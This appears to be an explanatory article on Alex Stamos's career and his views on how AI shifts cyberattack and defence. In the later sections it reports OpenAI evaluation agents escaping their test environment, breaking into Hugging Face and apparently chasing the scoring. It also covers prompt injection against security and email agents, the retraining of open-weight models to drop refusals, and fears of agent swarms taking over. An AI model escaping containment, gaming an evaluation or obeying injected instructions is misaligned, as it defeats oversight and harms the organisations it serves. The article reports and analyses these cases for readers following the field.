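# Alex Stamos on how AI changes cyber attack and defence

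## Who is Alex Stamos, and what experience do his views on AI rest on?

Alex Stamos (born 1979) is an American computer security executive. He ran security at Yahoo and Facebook, and founded the Stanford Internet Observatory (SIO), a programme that studied the abuse of online services. Since September 2026 he has been chief information security officer of Cognition, the company behind Devin, an AI coding agent that writes, tests and changes software over many steps on its own. Constantin (2026), in *‘Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday’*, reported the appointment and his view that the security problems AI raises are real but fixable, and that it was time "to get to work instead of freaking out". He also lectures at Stanford on cybersecurity and online safety, according to *Alex Stamos*, his speaker page for the AI conference HumanX.

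Reporters ask Stamos about AI and hacking largely because he has defended companies big enough for foreign intelligence services to attack. In a 2018 memo to Facebook staff, he estimated that he had spent three quarters of his youngest child's life as security chief of companies "in battle with the Russian intelligence services". He came to AI from security work rather than machine learning research, so he is better placed to explain how attackers work and why companies are slow to fix things than to predict how fast models will improve.

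### Yahoo and the email scanner

In 2004 Stamos co-founded iSEC Partners, a consulting firm that looked for security flaws in its clients' systems. The British security company NCC Group bought it in 2010. Stamos stayed on to lead technology at Artemis, a startup inside NCC that planned to create a part of the web where every site would have to meet minimum security standards.

Yahoo hired Stamos in 2014. At a conference in February 2015, he publicly challenged Michael Rogers, the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), over demands that companies build a way into their encryption for the authorities. He resigned from Yahoo four months later.

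Reuters reported why in a story that Fortune published as *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016). Yahoo had received a classified order to search its customers' incoming email for a particular string of characters. Its chief executive, Marissa Mayer, decided to comply and had the email engineers write the program without telling the security team. The security team found the program in May 2015, within weeks of its installation, and at first thought hackers had installed it. According to the report, Stamos told his staff that the company had left him out of a decision that hurt users' security, and that a programming flaw could have let outsiders read the stored messages.

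All of this comes from three anonymous sources, two of them former employees. Yahoo said only that it obeyed the law. Stamos declined to be interviewed, and his announcement that he was joining Facebook mentioned no trouble at Yahoo. So the motive is credible, but it was reported by other people, not by Stamos.

### Facebook and the 2016 election

Stamos was Facebook's chief security officer from mid-2015 until August 2018. During the 2016 presidential campaign, Russian operatives ran an influence operation (an organised, covert effort to sway opinion) on the site. They posed as gun-rights advocates, gay-rights supporters and anti-immigration activists, among others.

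In September 2017 Stamos announced that Facebook had found about 3,000 ads, costing roughly $100,000, from some 470 fake accounts and pages that probably operated out of Russia. Facebook later told Congress that Russia's Internet Research Agency had also published some 80,000 ordinary posts, which reached around 29 million people directly and as many as 126 million once shares were counted.

Accounts still differ on how much Stamos fought his own employer over this. Fox Business' *Facebook security chief plans to step down* (2018) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that Stamos and other security officials often wanted to disclose more about the Russian activity than the policy team did. Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, oversaw that team. Stamos rejected part of this account in the March 2018 memo, which BuzzFeed News later published in full, writing that Sandberg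 had "absolutely not" told him to leave Russia alone. He conceded that he had not always agreed with the company's compromises. He also wrote that organisational problems had impaired Facebook's election security work in 2016, and that he had asked for a reorganisation in late 2017 that ended up shrinking his own job.

Stamos also criticised himself in the memo, rejecting the role of lone hero and writing that he deserved "as much blame (or more)" as any other executive. By November 2018, however, he was spreading the blame more widely. CyberScoop's *Facebook’s former security boss embarks on apology tour* describes an opinion piece in which he admitted that Facebook should have acted much earlier, but also faulted journalists, government leaders and the intelligence agencies. He told a television interviewer that countering organised propaganda "was nobody's job at Facebook" in 2016, because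 his team was watching for more technical attacks. One could hold this against him, since deciding what counts as a security problem is a large part of a chief security officer's job.

His years there also overlap with the Cambridge Analytica affair. The political consultancy had harvested the data of up to 87 million users before he arrived. Facebook knew of this in 2015 but did not notify those users until 2018. Facebook later paid $100 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about it.

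He seems to have come away from 2016 worried about threats that no single department is responsible for. In the memo, he asked colleagues to "think adversarially" in every product decision, and he has repeated versions of that advice ever since.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory and the charge of censorship

Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018) reported that Stamos was leaving Facebook to teach and do research at Stanford. In 2019 he founded the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied influence operations, child safety and, later, how generative AI was affecting both. The Election Integrity Partnership of 2020 made the observatory famous and arguably led to its end.

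The Partnership joined the SIO with a centre at the University of Washington, the analysis firm Graphika and a research lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Renée DiResta (2026), the SIO's research manager and later Stamos's co-defendant, described the Partnership's routine in her newsletter post *Happy July 4! We beat Stephen Miller in court*. Analysts, most of them undergraduates, looked for viral rumours about voting, such as ballots in dumpsters or dead people on the rolls, and opened a file, or "ticket", for each one. Outsiders could send tips, and the researchers invited both major parties to do so. If a post seemed to seriously break a platform's own election rules, the team sometimes passed the ticket to the platform, which decided for itself whether to act. A smaller successor, the Virality Project, did similar work on rumours about Covid-19 vaccines.

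From late 2022, Mike Benz, a former Trump administration official, described all this as a government censorship scheme. His most quoted figure was 22 million censored tweets. According to DiResta, the number came from the Partnership's own report, which used a count made after the election of tweets that belonged to the most viral rumours, not of tweets that were removed. The claim reached the House Judiciary Committee, under Jim Jordan, through several journalists and Elon Musk. The committee subpoenaed Stanford's correspondence with officials and platforms, and Jordan published the tickets.

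The critics' argument about censorship by proxy is better than their argument about the 22 million. The First Amendment stops the US government from suppressing lawful speech but does not bind a university or a social media company, so an official who wants a post removed has a reason to let someone else ask. A research group suits this purpose because its requests carry expert authority, it talks to both officials and platforms, and the platforms know that the same government can regulate them. Nobody has to give an order. The person whose post disappears may never learn who flagged it, and so has no one to challenge. America First Legal's *VICTORY — U.S. District Court Denies Stanford Internet Observatory, Atlantic Council* more bluntly calls this a "mass-surveillance and censorship program". Some of the factual basis is sound. The researchers did recommend that platforms remove certain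 posts, and they conceded in court that platforms sometimes acted after hearing from them.

Two lawsuits tested the theory. The defendants in *Murthy v. Missouri* were federal officials, not Stanford, but the Partnership figured in the case. On 4 July 2023 Judge Terry Doughty, in Louisiana, barred much of the government from communicating with platforms about protected speech. DiResta says the judge's opinion attributed a sentence to her four times that she never spoke. An appeals court undid most of the order, and in June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the rest because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had caused the moderation they complained of. This left the underlying legal question unanswered, as the privacy advocacy group EPIC pointed out. The case ended in March 2026 with a settlement. It bars three federal bodies for ten years from threatening platforms into removing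 protected speech, according to *Government Censorship Case Ends With New Limits on Agency Pressure*, a report on the Standing for Freedom Center's advocacy site.

*Hines v. Stamos* was a lawsuit against the researchers themselves. America First Legal, which Stephen Miller founded, filed it in May 2023 for Jill Hines, a Louisiana health activist, and Jim Hoft, who runs the website The Gateway Pundit. The defendants included Stamos, DiResta, Stanford and several of their partners. They replied that nobody at either project had colluded with the government to pressure a platform, and that the platforms had judged the flagged posts under their own policies. Stanford argued more broadly that such suits and congressional inquiries chill freedom of inquiry. Techdirt's *Censorship Lawsuit Against Disinformation Researchers Dismissed* also makes a forceful free speech argument for the researchers,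 that a private person who tells a company that a post breaks its rules is exercising the same right the plaintiffs accused the researchers of attacking.

The case went to Doughty again. He let the plaintiffs search the defendants' files, and on 1 July 2026 he dismissed the suit. Hines's material had appeared in only one ticket, which an analyst had marked as out of scope. Hoft had more evidence, since nineteen tickets involved The Gateway Pundit and some included recommendations for removal. Platforms replied variously that they were reviewing a post, that it broke no rule, or that they had already labelled it. Nothing connected the researchers to Twitter's suspension of Hoft's account in February 2021, and Doughty agreed with the defendants that the search had found no factual basis for coercion.

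That finding carries weight because the same judge had been so receptive to the theory three years earlier. But the ruling was that these two plaintiffs had no standing to sue, and the final order was "without prejudice", so they may try again. DiResta is a party to the case, and the figures are her own. They show that platforms took no action about two thirds of the time and mostly added labels when they did act. But her opponents have had the tickets for years and could have produced better numbers.

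By then the SIO had effectively shut down. Stamos, who had raised most of its money, left in November 2023, citing the toll of the political pressure. In June 2024 Stanford cut several jobs and let DiResta's contract lapse. The university denied that it was dismantling the programme. It said that the founding grants were running out and that the child safety work and the journal would continue. DiResta blames the lawsuits and subpoenas, which cost Stanford millions. Both explanations could be true, because a programme under subpoena that has just lost its main fundraiser will have trouble finding new grants.

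### Back to the security industry

Stamos had also worked in business throughout. In 2021 he and Chris Krebs, the former head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, set up a consultancy, Krebs Stamos Group. Its first client was SolarWinds, a software maker whose product suspected Russian hackers had used to get into government departments and companies. The security firm SentinelOne bought the consultancy in 2023 and made Stamos its chief trust officer, as Security Magazine reported. SentinelOne announced in August 2024 that he would take over as chief information security officer, in charge of its security engineering and operations.

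A year later he moved to Corridor, a startup with five employees that looked for security flaws in code, much of it AI-written. Two of his former Stanford students, Jack Cable and Ashwin Ramaswami, had founded it. Axios' *Corridor raises $5.4M, hires Alex Stamos as security leader* (2025) lists him as its new chief security officer and an investor. A Corridor (2026) release of 18 March and the HumanX page list him as chief product officer, but nine days after the release Otto (2026), in *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, still called him chief security officer. Most likely he changed jobs inside the company before March and Otto used the old title.

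Cognition has since absorbed Corridor too, in a deal that Cable and Ramaswami (2026) announced in *Corridor is Joining Cognition* on 28 October, a month after Stamos's own move. In December Cognition (2026) put its valuation at $78 billion and said that about a fifth of Devin's sessions now involve security work. Stamos therefore warns about AI-driven attacks as an officer of a company that sells protection against them.

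### The vocabulary of an attack

One real case illustrates most of the technical terms in Stamos's argument about AI. Older versions of Windows had a mistake in the part that shares files between computers, which let a carefully malformed message make the receiving machine run the sender's instructions. A flaw that an attacker can use is called a *vulnerability*. Breaking in also requires an *exploit*, which is working code that uses the flaw to make the system do what the attacker wants. The NSA wrote an exploit for this flaw called EternalBlue.

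Microsoft could not correct the mistake until it knew about it. A vulnerability with no correction available is called a *zero-day*, and the correction is called a *patch*. Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. EternalBlue leaked onto the internet the next month, and in May criminals built it into WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world and demanded a ransom. The patch helped only those who had already installed it. Otto notes that EternalBlue stayed useful to attackers for years.

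The exploit is one step in a *kill chain*, the full sequence of steps in an attack. An attacker finds out which machines are exposed, breaks into one, moves from there to others, and finally steals data, shuts systems down or extorts money. WannaCry went through its chain without a human operator, searching for more unpatched machines and copying itself to them, but it could only repeat the one method its makers had given it.

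The last term, *open-weight model*, means an AI model whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, the two Chinese families that Stamos mentions most readily, are of this kind. Users can run these models on their own machines and retrain them until they stop refusing requests such as writing the next EternalBlue, and the developer cannot take back the downloaded copies. The most capable systems, or *frontier models*, usually run on servers that their developer or a cloud provider controls, so the developer can train the model to refuse such requests, watch for them and close the user's account.

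## Why does Stamos say that AI now helps attackers more than defenders?

In 2023 Stamos thought the balance might favour defenders. His written statement to a House subcommittee that December, *Considering DHS’ and CISA’s Role in Securing Artificial Intelligence* (Stamos, 2023), listed four ways attackers were likely to use AI. Attackers already scan the internet for exposed machines and run scripts against them when a new flaw comes out, and AI could speed this up by automating the steps that still need a person. AI could also write exploits by analysing finished programs. It could run malware that chooses its own route through a network, even one cut off from the internet. (Stuxnet, the worm aimed at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, had come closest to this, but its makers needed detailed knowledge of the plant.) Criminals were already using language models to write scam messages and ransom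 demands in good English.

Stamos concluded that "defenders may currently have an advantage" because security companies had spent a decade building AI into their products. He worked for one of those companies, SentinelOne, at the time. He also warned that attackers would soon catch up, so his later view that AI helps attackers more is less of a reversal than it looks.

He seems to have underestimated how good AI would get at finding unknown flaws. The four uses mostly concern flaws already public and programs already known to be weak. He mentioned bug-finding more clearly as a benefit to defenders, with tools that warn programmers about insecure code while they write it.

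### The 23-year-old flaw

His argument now centres on bug-finding. In KQED's *Anthropic’s New AI Mythos Is a Cybersecurity Game-Changer* (2026), a radio interview from April, he said that models had matched or slightly surpassed the best human researchers around November 2025, when the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. The interview was about Claude Mythos, a stronger model that Anthropic had given only to selected companies and open-source projects, but Stamos thought Opus was the more important step.

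Stamos's example is a bug in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and billions of other devices. Claude found the bug, which dates from 2003, and Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported it. Hundreds of engineers had looked at that code, and Stamos assumes that American, Chinese and Russian agencies had too, because a spy would want to break in there. According to *Defending Against Superhuman Intelligence with Alex Stamos*, the cyber insurer Coalition's account of a talk he gave in 2026, Claude Opus also supplied an exploit.

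One bug is weak evidence for a general claim, especially when the evidence comes from the company that sells the model. Stamos also can't know that every agency missed the bug, because an agency that had found it would have kept it secret and used it.

He has broader evidence, though it is informal. In a June interview about the government's ban on two Anthropic models, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), he said that mediocre 22-year-old bug hunters had suddenly begun to repeatedly report very complicated flaws with good exploits. He compared it to a school track meet where everyone runs a world record and the spectators start to suspect steroids. He would still choose a few human experts over a model, but they are extremely expensive and can take months to find one bug, while a company can run as many copies of a model as it has chips and power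 for.

### From a cheap flaw to an attack

Stamos thinks AI helps attackers more because defenders have more to do after a bug is found. He agrees that easier bug-finding also helps defenders, since the same models can write patches. But an attacker can profit from one flaw in one victim's systems, while defenders have to confirm the bug, write a patch, check that it breaks nothing, and get every organisation that uses the software to install it. AI speeds up some of this work, but a hospital may still delay a patch to avoid restarting its machines on a weekday. Stamos told Otto in March that the AI companies had a backlog of thousands of bugs that they lacked the capacity to verify or patch. Kevin Mandia, who founded the AI security company Armadin, added in the same conversation that one attacker can create work for millions of defenders.

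More people can now attack, too. Stamos does not think a complete novice can do much with these models, but he told Hendrix that anyone who knows a little about security can find serious bugs in some obscure open-source program and get working exploits for them. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar point in July in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, where he argued that computers let people do things without knowing how to do them. "Script kiddies", who run attack tools that other people wrote, were an early case, and AI is producing many more. Schneier worries about this partly because long training usually instils a code of ethics, which is why murderous doctors are rare. I find this argument weaker for hackers than for doctors, because there are already many professional extortion groups.

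The later steps of the kill chain, after the break-in, also need less human work now. Stamos told KQED that threat reports from Anthropic and OpenAI show advanced groups handing parts of this work to AI. Each of these tasks used to take a person's time, which limited how many victims a group could handle. Ready-made tools now exist as well. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes how the non-profit began scanning daily for exposed copies of 15 tools built to find and break into vulnerable systems with minimal human involvement.

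In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (2026), found that about 700 agents joined the attack and seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. The podcast Big Technology, which interviewed Stamos about the break-in, presented it as a major leap in AI's ability to carry out long attacks on its own, and as a warning against giving such systems broad goals without enough safeguards. By September, Stamos was treating the summer's incidents as a sign of what ordinary crime would look like. Constantin reported Stamos's prediction that ransomware groups would automate every step of their attacks.

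Other security experts think the summer's incidents caused too much alarm. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former CISA official, says companies can monitor their agents, limit their permissions and detect odd behaviour. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, rejects a warning by Anthropic's chief executive that a swarm of agents could take over the entire internet, because the chief executive does not explain how the swarm would survive or escape the police.

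These are good answers to the claim that AI agents will inevitably get out of control, but Stamos is mostly worried about threats to computer security. He calls them far more urgent than the "existential" ones, according to the podcast description for Persuasion's *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*. Hartman's controls would help OpenAI contain its own agents, but a ransomware gang doesn't want to contain its agents, so the victims have to stop them. Schneier thinks the standard advice to those victims still holds but that they need to follow it much faster, and Stamos doubts whether most of them can.

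### Open-weight models as the clock

In April Stamos estimated that open-weight models were six to twelve months behind the best American ones. He treats that gap as the time defenders have to find and fix the flaws that today's frontier models can find. Once open-weight models catch up, he told Otto, "every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" would have the capability of an elite researcher. Attackers can also run these models on their own machines, which avoids leaving the logs that police can obtain from the company when someone uses Claude or GPT for a crime.

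Schneier is more pessimistic about the deadline. He wrote in July that smaller open models, especially several working together, were already as good as the frontier ones, and that having companies report malicious prompts would gain "a few months at best".

The cost of computing may limit how much AI helps attackers. Matt Tait, who used to work for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told people worried about escaping models that frontier systems need machines that are "functionally supercomputers". He was discussing whether Anthropic's models could copy themselves and run in the wild. Large open-weight models are also hard to run, though less so. Stamos said that GLM 5.2, a Chinese model released in June that came within a couple of percentage points of Claude Opus 4.8 on several coding tasks, was too big for normal home hardware, but he added that many providers, including American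 ones, would run it cheaply.

That answer weakens his point about logs. A hosting provider has a customer account and may keep records, so an attacker who rents a large model has less privacy than one who runs a small model at home. An organised gang can probably get around this with its own servers or a false identity. It is more of an obstacle for the 19-year-old, at least until models of that quality fit on cheaper machines.

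### The breaches of October 2026

Stamos's warnings seemed to come true in October. Le Fil IA's *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), an AI-written French summary of his November interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, says he described a continuous wave of break-ins. Attackers hit several cloud companies that specialise in AI, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. They also broke into Fireworks, an AI service provider, and used stolen access keys to enter Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. From there, a malicious plugin went out to about 5,000 companies. This was probably the tampered Claude Code extension described in The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The 5,000 are possible breaches, and far fewer companies may have lost anything.

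It is hard to say how much AI contributed to the Binance theft. The company lost more than $6 billion, a record, and The Hacker News' *FBI Links North Korea's TraderTraitor to Record $6.43 Billion Binance Crypto Heist* (2026) reports that the FBI blamed hackers linked to North Korea. Binance said the hackers used fake job interviews, malicious developer tools and an internal AI tool (Ahmed, *Binance Hack*, 2026). Deceiving employees is an old method that AI can improve, and Stamos has shown audiences how convincing face-swapping in video interviews has become. But his main argument is about bugs, and the theft is little evidence for or against it.

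The PHP flaws are a better test of that argument. PHP is a programming language that runs most of the web, and the two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server without logging in. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, counts them among the flaws AI discovered. Repair was also slow. Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, reported that a small team of maintainers had known of the bug for two years.

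Attackers moved as fast as Stamos had said they would. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the patches, and reported that mass activity began soon after the patches. Most of these attempts failed. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that a day after the patches, the internet company Cloudflare had counted millions of attempts, while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), by GreyNoise, a company that sets up decoy servers to watch for attacks, recorded 209,276 attempts by 28 October and two successes, both by the same attacker.

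Some attackers did get into real systems. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) describes how a group with suspected links to China took over 25 servers on 25 October, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream found signs that AI had helped write the attackers' code. The attackers had set up the open-weight models DeepSeek and Kimi, as Stamos would expect, but they had also installed Anthropic's Claude Code, so the risk of leaving logs had apparently not put them off American tools entirely. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports a separate theft of login secrets from a European government body, also with signs that AI agents were involved.

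The flaws led to a few serious, targeted break-ins, but there was no sign of mass exploitation in the first week (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). One reason is that the flaws were hard to exploit. Another may be that defenders reacted quickly. Kerner (2026), in *PHP2Shell explained*, describes mass patching worldwide, and Japanese banks took services offline. That is encouraging, but few flaws get this much publicity, and an IT department cannot treat every patch as an emergency.

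His dated predictions have held up as follows.

| Prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| March 2026: AI will produce sophisticated exploits on demand in "six months or a year" | Largely borne out. Stamos said in June that people were using AI to write working exploits every day, and the October attack on 25 servers used a custom exploit with signs of AI help. |
| April 2026: open-weight models are six to twelve months behind frontier models | Plausible. GLM 5.2 came close to Opus 4.8 on coding in June, though that does not settle how well it hacks. Schneier thought the gap had already closed. |
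| September 2026: "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday" | Right about speed, unproven about ransom. Attacks on PHP began before the patches, but no wave of extortion clearly followed. |

The last prediction refers to Patch Tuesday, the day each month when Microsoft releases its patches. A patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and Stamos expects AI to turn that information into ransomware attacks by the next day. Only one figure bears directly on this, and it is weak evidence. *Last Week in Threats* (2026), from the small security vendor Focused Hunts, counted 221 victims named by ransomware groups in the week after the PHP patches, up 9% on the week before. The increase could easily be ordinary variation, and gangs often name their victims weeks after breaking in.

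### Will the flaws run out?

How long the attackers' advantage lasts depends on how many flaws are left to find. Stamos offers two scenarios and does not claim to know which is right. In the hopeful one, existing software contains a limited number of flaws that humans missed and AI can find. Attackers and defenders are both finding them, so fewer remain, and after some terrible years security returns to being, in his words, "just bad".

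In the darker scenario, each new model adds to the pool of findable flaws by discovering kinds that nobody had thought of. Stamos takes this seriously because much software is written in languages that do not stop a program from writing to the wrong part of its memory, and hardly any has been mathematically proven to behave as intended. He told Otto that perhaps none of this code is secure against a good enough bug-finding machine. The world would then have to rebuild its basic software, "and nobody is doing that".

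New flaws were still appearing a year after Opus 4.5. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026), from November, lists attacks on a flaw called SSHole and another serious flaw in APT, a tool for installing software on Linux. But new flaws would also still be appearing after one year if the pool were finite but very large. Code that earlier models have already searched thoroughly would be better evidence. Stamos was hopeful about this in June, when he said that the Linux kernel had been a good place for an amateur to look for bugs the year before but no longer was. But the group that took over the 25 servers in October combined the PHP flaws with a Linux kernel flaw that had become public only in May. If newer models keep finding serious bugs in the kernel after several rounds of searching and patching, the darker scenario will look more likely.

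## How does Stamos think defenders can keep up, and who should have the strongest models?

Stamos thinks companies will need more than patching, whether or not the flaws run out. He told Hendrix that they also need AI to detect intruders and respond to them. He already thought so in 2023, before models were much good at finding bugs. He testified that year that he was "quite pessimistic" about American cybersecurity, largely because there were too few qualified people, and that he hoped AI would make up for some of the shortage.

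### AI in the security operations centre

A company's computers record logins, connections and the programs they start. The *security operations centre*, the team that watches these records for attacks, receives far more of them than people can read. Stamos proposed that AI agents sort through the records and show an ordinary IT team what is happening across the network. The agents would also respond to alerts around the clock, waking a human to check their decisions. An investigator could ask in plain English which computers had contacted a secure network in the last eight hours, without having to write a database query in exact syntax.

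He also wanted AI to explain suspicious programs. Normally a specialist examines such a program with a disassembler, which turns it back into readable low-level instructions, and a debugger, which runs it step by step. Few companies can afford to employ someone to do this full time. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the security company Socket said that an OpenAI model had identified a malicious software package in six seconds. But Cisco, which scans its own products with such models, found that they work best for mature organisations with experienced testers. So AI may be more useful to a good security team than to the ordinary IT worker Stamos had in mind.

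His most ambitious proposal was to have AI respond to attacks automatically. Existing tools follow rules written in advance, such as disconnecting any laptop that contacts a known criminal server. These rules take a lot of work to set up and fail when an attacker does something unexpected. Stamos thought AI should be able to respond in ways its operators had not fully foreseen, which he called "a scary idea" but probably necessary. Coalition reports that by 2026 he was predicting that a ten-minute response would be too slow and that people would have to trust AI to decide for them. Kevin Mandia told Otto that the attack agents his company had built could evade the detection software on a network's computers in under an hour.

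Humans would probably struggle to supervise decisions made that fast. A reviewer can correct a decision afterwards, but a hospital may already have lost access to its patient records because the AI mistook a doctor for an intruder. The AI also has to read emails and scripts that attackers wrote. This exposes it to *prompt injection*, in which text it reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions, for example to mark a malicious script as harmless. A company could reduce the danger by letting the AI disconnect a single laptop on its own but requiring a person's approval to shut down anything vital.

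In 2023 Stamos expected AI to leave plenty of well-paid jobs for people supervising agents, but in 2026 he warned that companies were automating the entry-level jobs through which people get into security. Those are also the jobs where future supervisors learn what a real attack looks like. A company that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately and can hope to hire senior staff from competitors later, but this stops working if the competitors stop hiring juniors too.

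### Surviving a break-in

Stamos advises large companies to assume someone will get in, and to spend more on detecting intruders and recovering from attacks. Banks and operators of critical infrastructure should keep *air-gapped* backups, which are copies not connected to the main network. Otherwise a ransomware gang that controls the network can destroy the backups too.

Backups don't protect against the other common threat, that the gang will publish what it has stolen, so Stamos tells small businesses to delete data they don't need. He also thinks many of them could work entirely in a web browser, using Chromebooks and cloud services, and become almost unhackable. He says those that can't should find a security provider they trust. His 2023 testimony helps explain why he prefers simple systems. He said many companies still ran Windows networks with an old design, whose weaknesses professional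 attackers knew well, and found the newer versions too expensive.

"Almost unhackable" is too optimistic. Someone with an employee's password can read cloud files from anywhere, and a break-in at the provider may expose all its customers. But a small business without its own servers at least doesn't have to patch them.

Most of this advice is old, and *A Practical Guide to Security in November 2026* (Cable, 2026) argues that the old practices still work. An attacker doesn't need sophisticated AI to use a stolen password or an unpatched server, and AI doesn't prevent a company from fixing either problem. According to *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says* (Starks, 2026), Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, similarly said that AI had revealed long-standing problems more than it had created new ones.

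AI agents are partly an exception. Stamos warned at Coalition's conference that companies rushing to adopt AI tools were adding new risks. An agent that handles a company's email needs access to its accounts, and it reads messages from strangers. The model receives both its employer's instructions and the strangers' messages as text, and may not tell them apart. A hidden instruction in an email could then lead the agent to send customer records to an outsider, without anyone stealing a password. Attackers can also tamper with the tool itself, as they did with the Claude Code extension in October. The most useful precaution is again an old one, giving each agent only the access its task requires.

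### Can AI write safer code than people?

Stamos's work at Corridor focused on the flaws that AI adds to software. Coding agents write far more code than people can review. Cognition (2026) said in July that companies' monthly security findings were climbing from about 1,000 to more than 10,000 in six months. The number would also rise if companies wrote more code or got better at finding flaws, so it does not show that AI writes worse code than people do. The figure comes from a press release for a product that finds and fixes such flaws.

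But Stamos doubts that people can write safe code any more either, now that machines can find mistakes no human would notice. He wants companies to have AI check new code and fix the bugs in old code. Even a model that makes mistakes in a first draft can catch them on review. He told Hendrix that a model which could not find bugs could not write secure code.

Rewriting old programs in a safer language can remove whole classes of flaws, such as most of the memory errors behind many serious break-ins. Cognition says in *More Devins in More Places* that Mercedes-Benz used Devin to cut an eight-month modernisation project to eight days, and that the Brazilian bank Itaú fixes 70% of its security vulnerabilities automatically. Cognition sells Devin, and its figures don't show how serious the flaws were or whether the new code introduced others. Rewriting is also risky because other systems often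 depend on undocumented quirks of the old program.

In March, Stamos said that the world might have to rebuild its basic software and that nobody was doing it. The second claim was a slight exaggeration even then, because researchers had already proved mathematically that seL4, the core of an operating system, behaves as specified, but the work took 20 person-years.

Such a proof covers every input within stated limits, while a test tries only some inputs. But the proof covers only the properties that someone chose to state, so a program proven to handle memory correctly can still show a customer's file to the wrong person.

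### The price of defence

By September 2026 Stamos was describing security as an economic problem as well as a technical one. In an article that Constantin reported, he wrote that only the richest companies and countries could afford the models that find serious bugs, and that a public school district or small community bank had no chance. He wrote that attackers would run open-weight models on cheap hardware at almost no cost. In June he had told Hendrix that the security company Palo Alto Networks had spent about $1 million scanning its own code with Anthropic's Mythos.

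The comparison with a school district is a bit misleading, because a district writes little software. Microsoft or an open-source project can scan a program once for everyone who uses it. The district's main work is installing the patches and watching its network, which it has to do every day with few staff. A small software company, or the group of volunteers who maintain a language such as PHP, would be a better example for his argument.

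Axios notes that some attackers can't afford the computing these models require, and that Britain's AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments AI companies use to measure usage) in some tests. Defenders can also use cheap open-weight models, as Stamos expected them to do with GLM 5.2. Still, an attacker can pay for the search with ransom money, while a defender earns nothing from it.

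In August, more than 100 organisations proposed a partial remedy in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They advised using cheaper models for most checks and saving frontier models for the hardest problems. They also asked governments and AI companies to pay for help for hospitals, water utilities and others with small budgets. Axios pointed out in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines.

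Only organisations could sign the letter, so Stamos did not sign it in his own name. Cybersecurity News' *100+ Tech and Security Organizations Call for Global Cyber Defense Surge* names 21 of the roughly 118 signatories. Neither Corridor, where he then worked, nor Cognition is among them, though either could be among the rest.

Much of his advice matches what his employers sell. When he recommended AI-run security operations to Congress in 2023, he worked for SentinelOne, and a footnote in his testimony named its product, Purple AI. Corridor, another employer, sold security checks for AI-written code while he was warning about such code. His argument about cost appeared in the article announcing his move to Cognition, which advertises its Security Swarm as cheaper than the next most accurate alternative. Cognition also charges customers, including government agencies, to rewrite old software,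 according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Coder ‘Devin’ Aims to Modernize Government Systems* (2026).

He may well have joined these companies because he already believed in what they were building, and nobody makes much money from his advice to delete data and buy Chromebooks. But Stamos joked to Coalition's audience that anyone who claims to know the future of security "is trying to sell you something". Most of the evidence so far that AI can safely rewrite a bank's software comes from companies that sell the service, so a buyer should want independent evidence before accepting the claim.

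### The ban on Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government briefly took two of the strongest models away from defenders, the opposite of what Stamos wanted. Mythos 5 was available only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities but more safeguards, and was available to the public. On Friday 12 June, the same week Anthropic released Fable 5, the government barred foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

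The order gave no details of the national security concern, according to the company statement quoted in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the administration said it feared hostile users could get round Fable's safeguards. Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its servers, had found weaknesses in one of them during testing.

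By Sunday Stamos had organised an open letter to Cairncross and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. More than 40 security experts had signed by that evening, and the total later reached about 100. They argued that the ban hurt defenders and that GPT-5.5, older Anthropic models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7 also had the abilities Amazon had drawn out of Fable. They added that Fable's safeguards were so strict that security people had joked about them on launch day.

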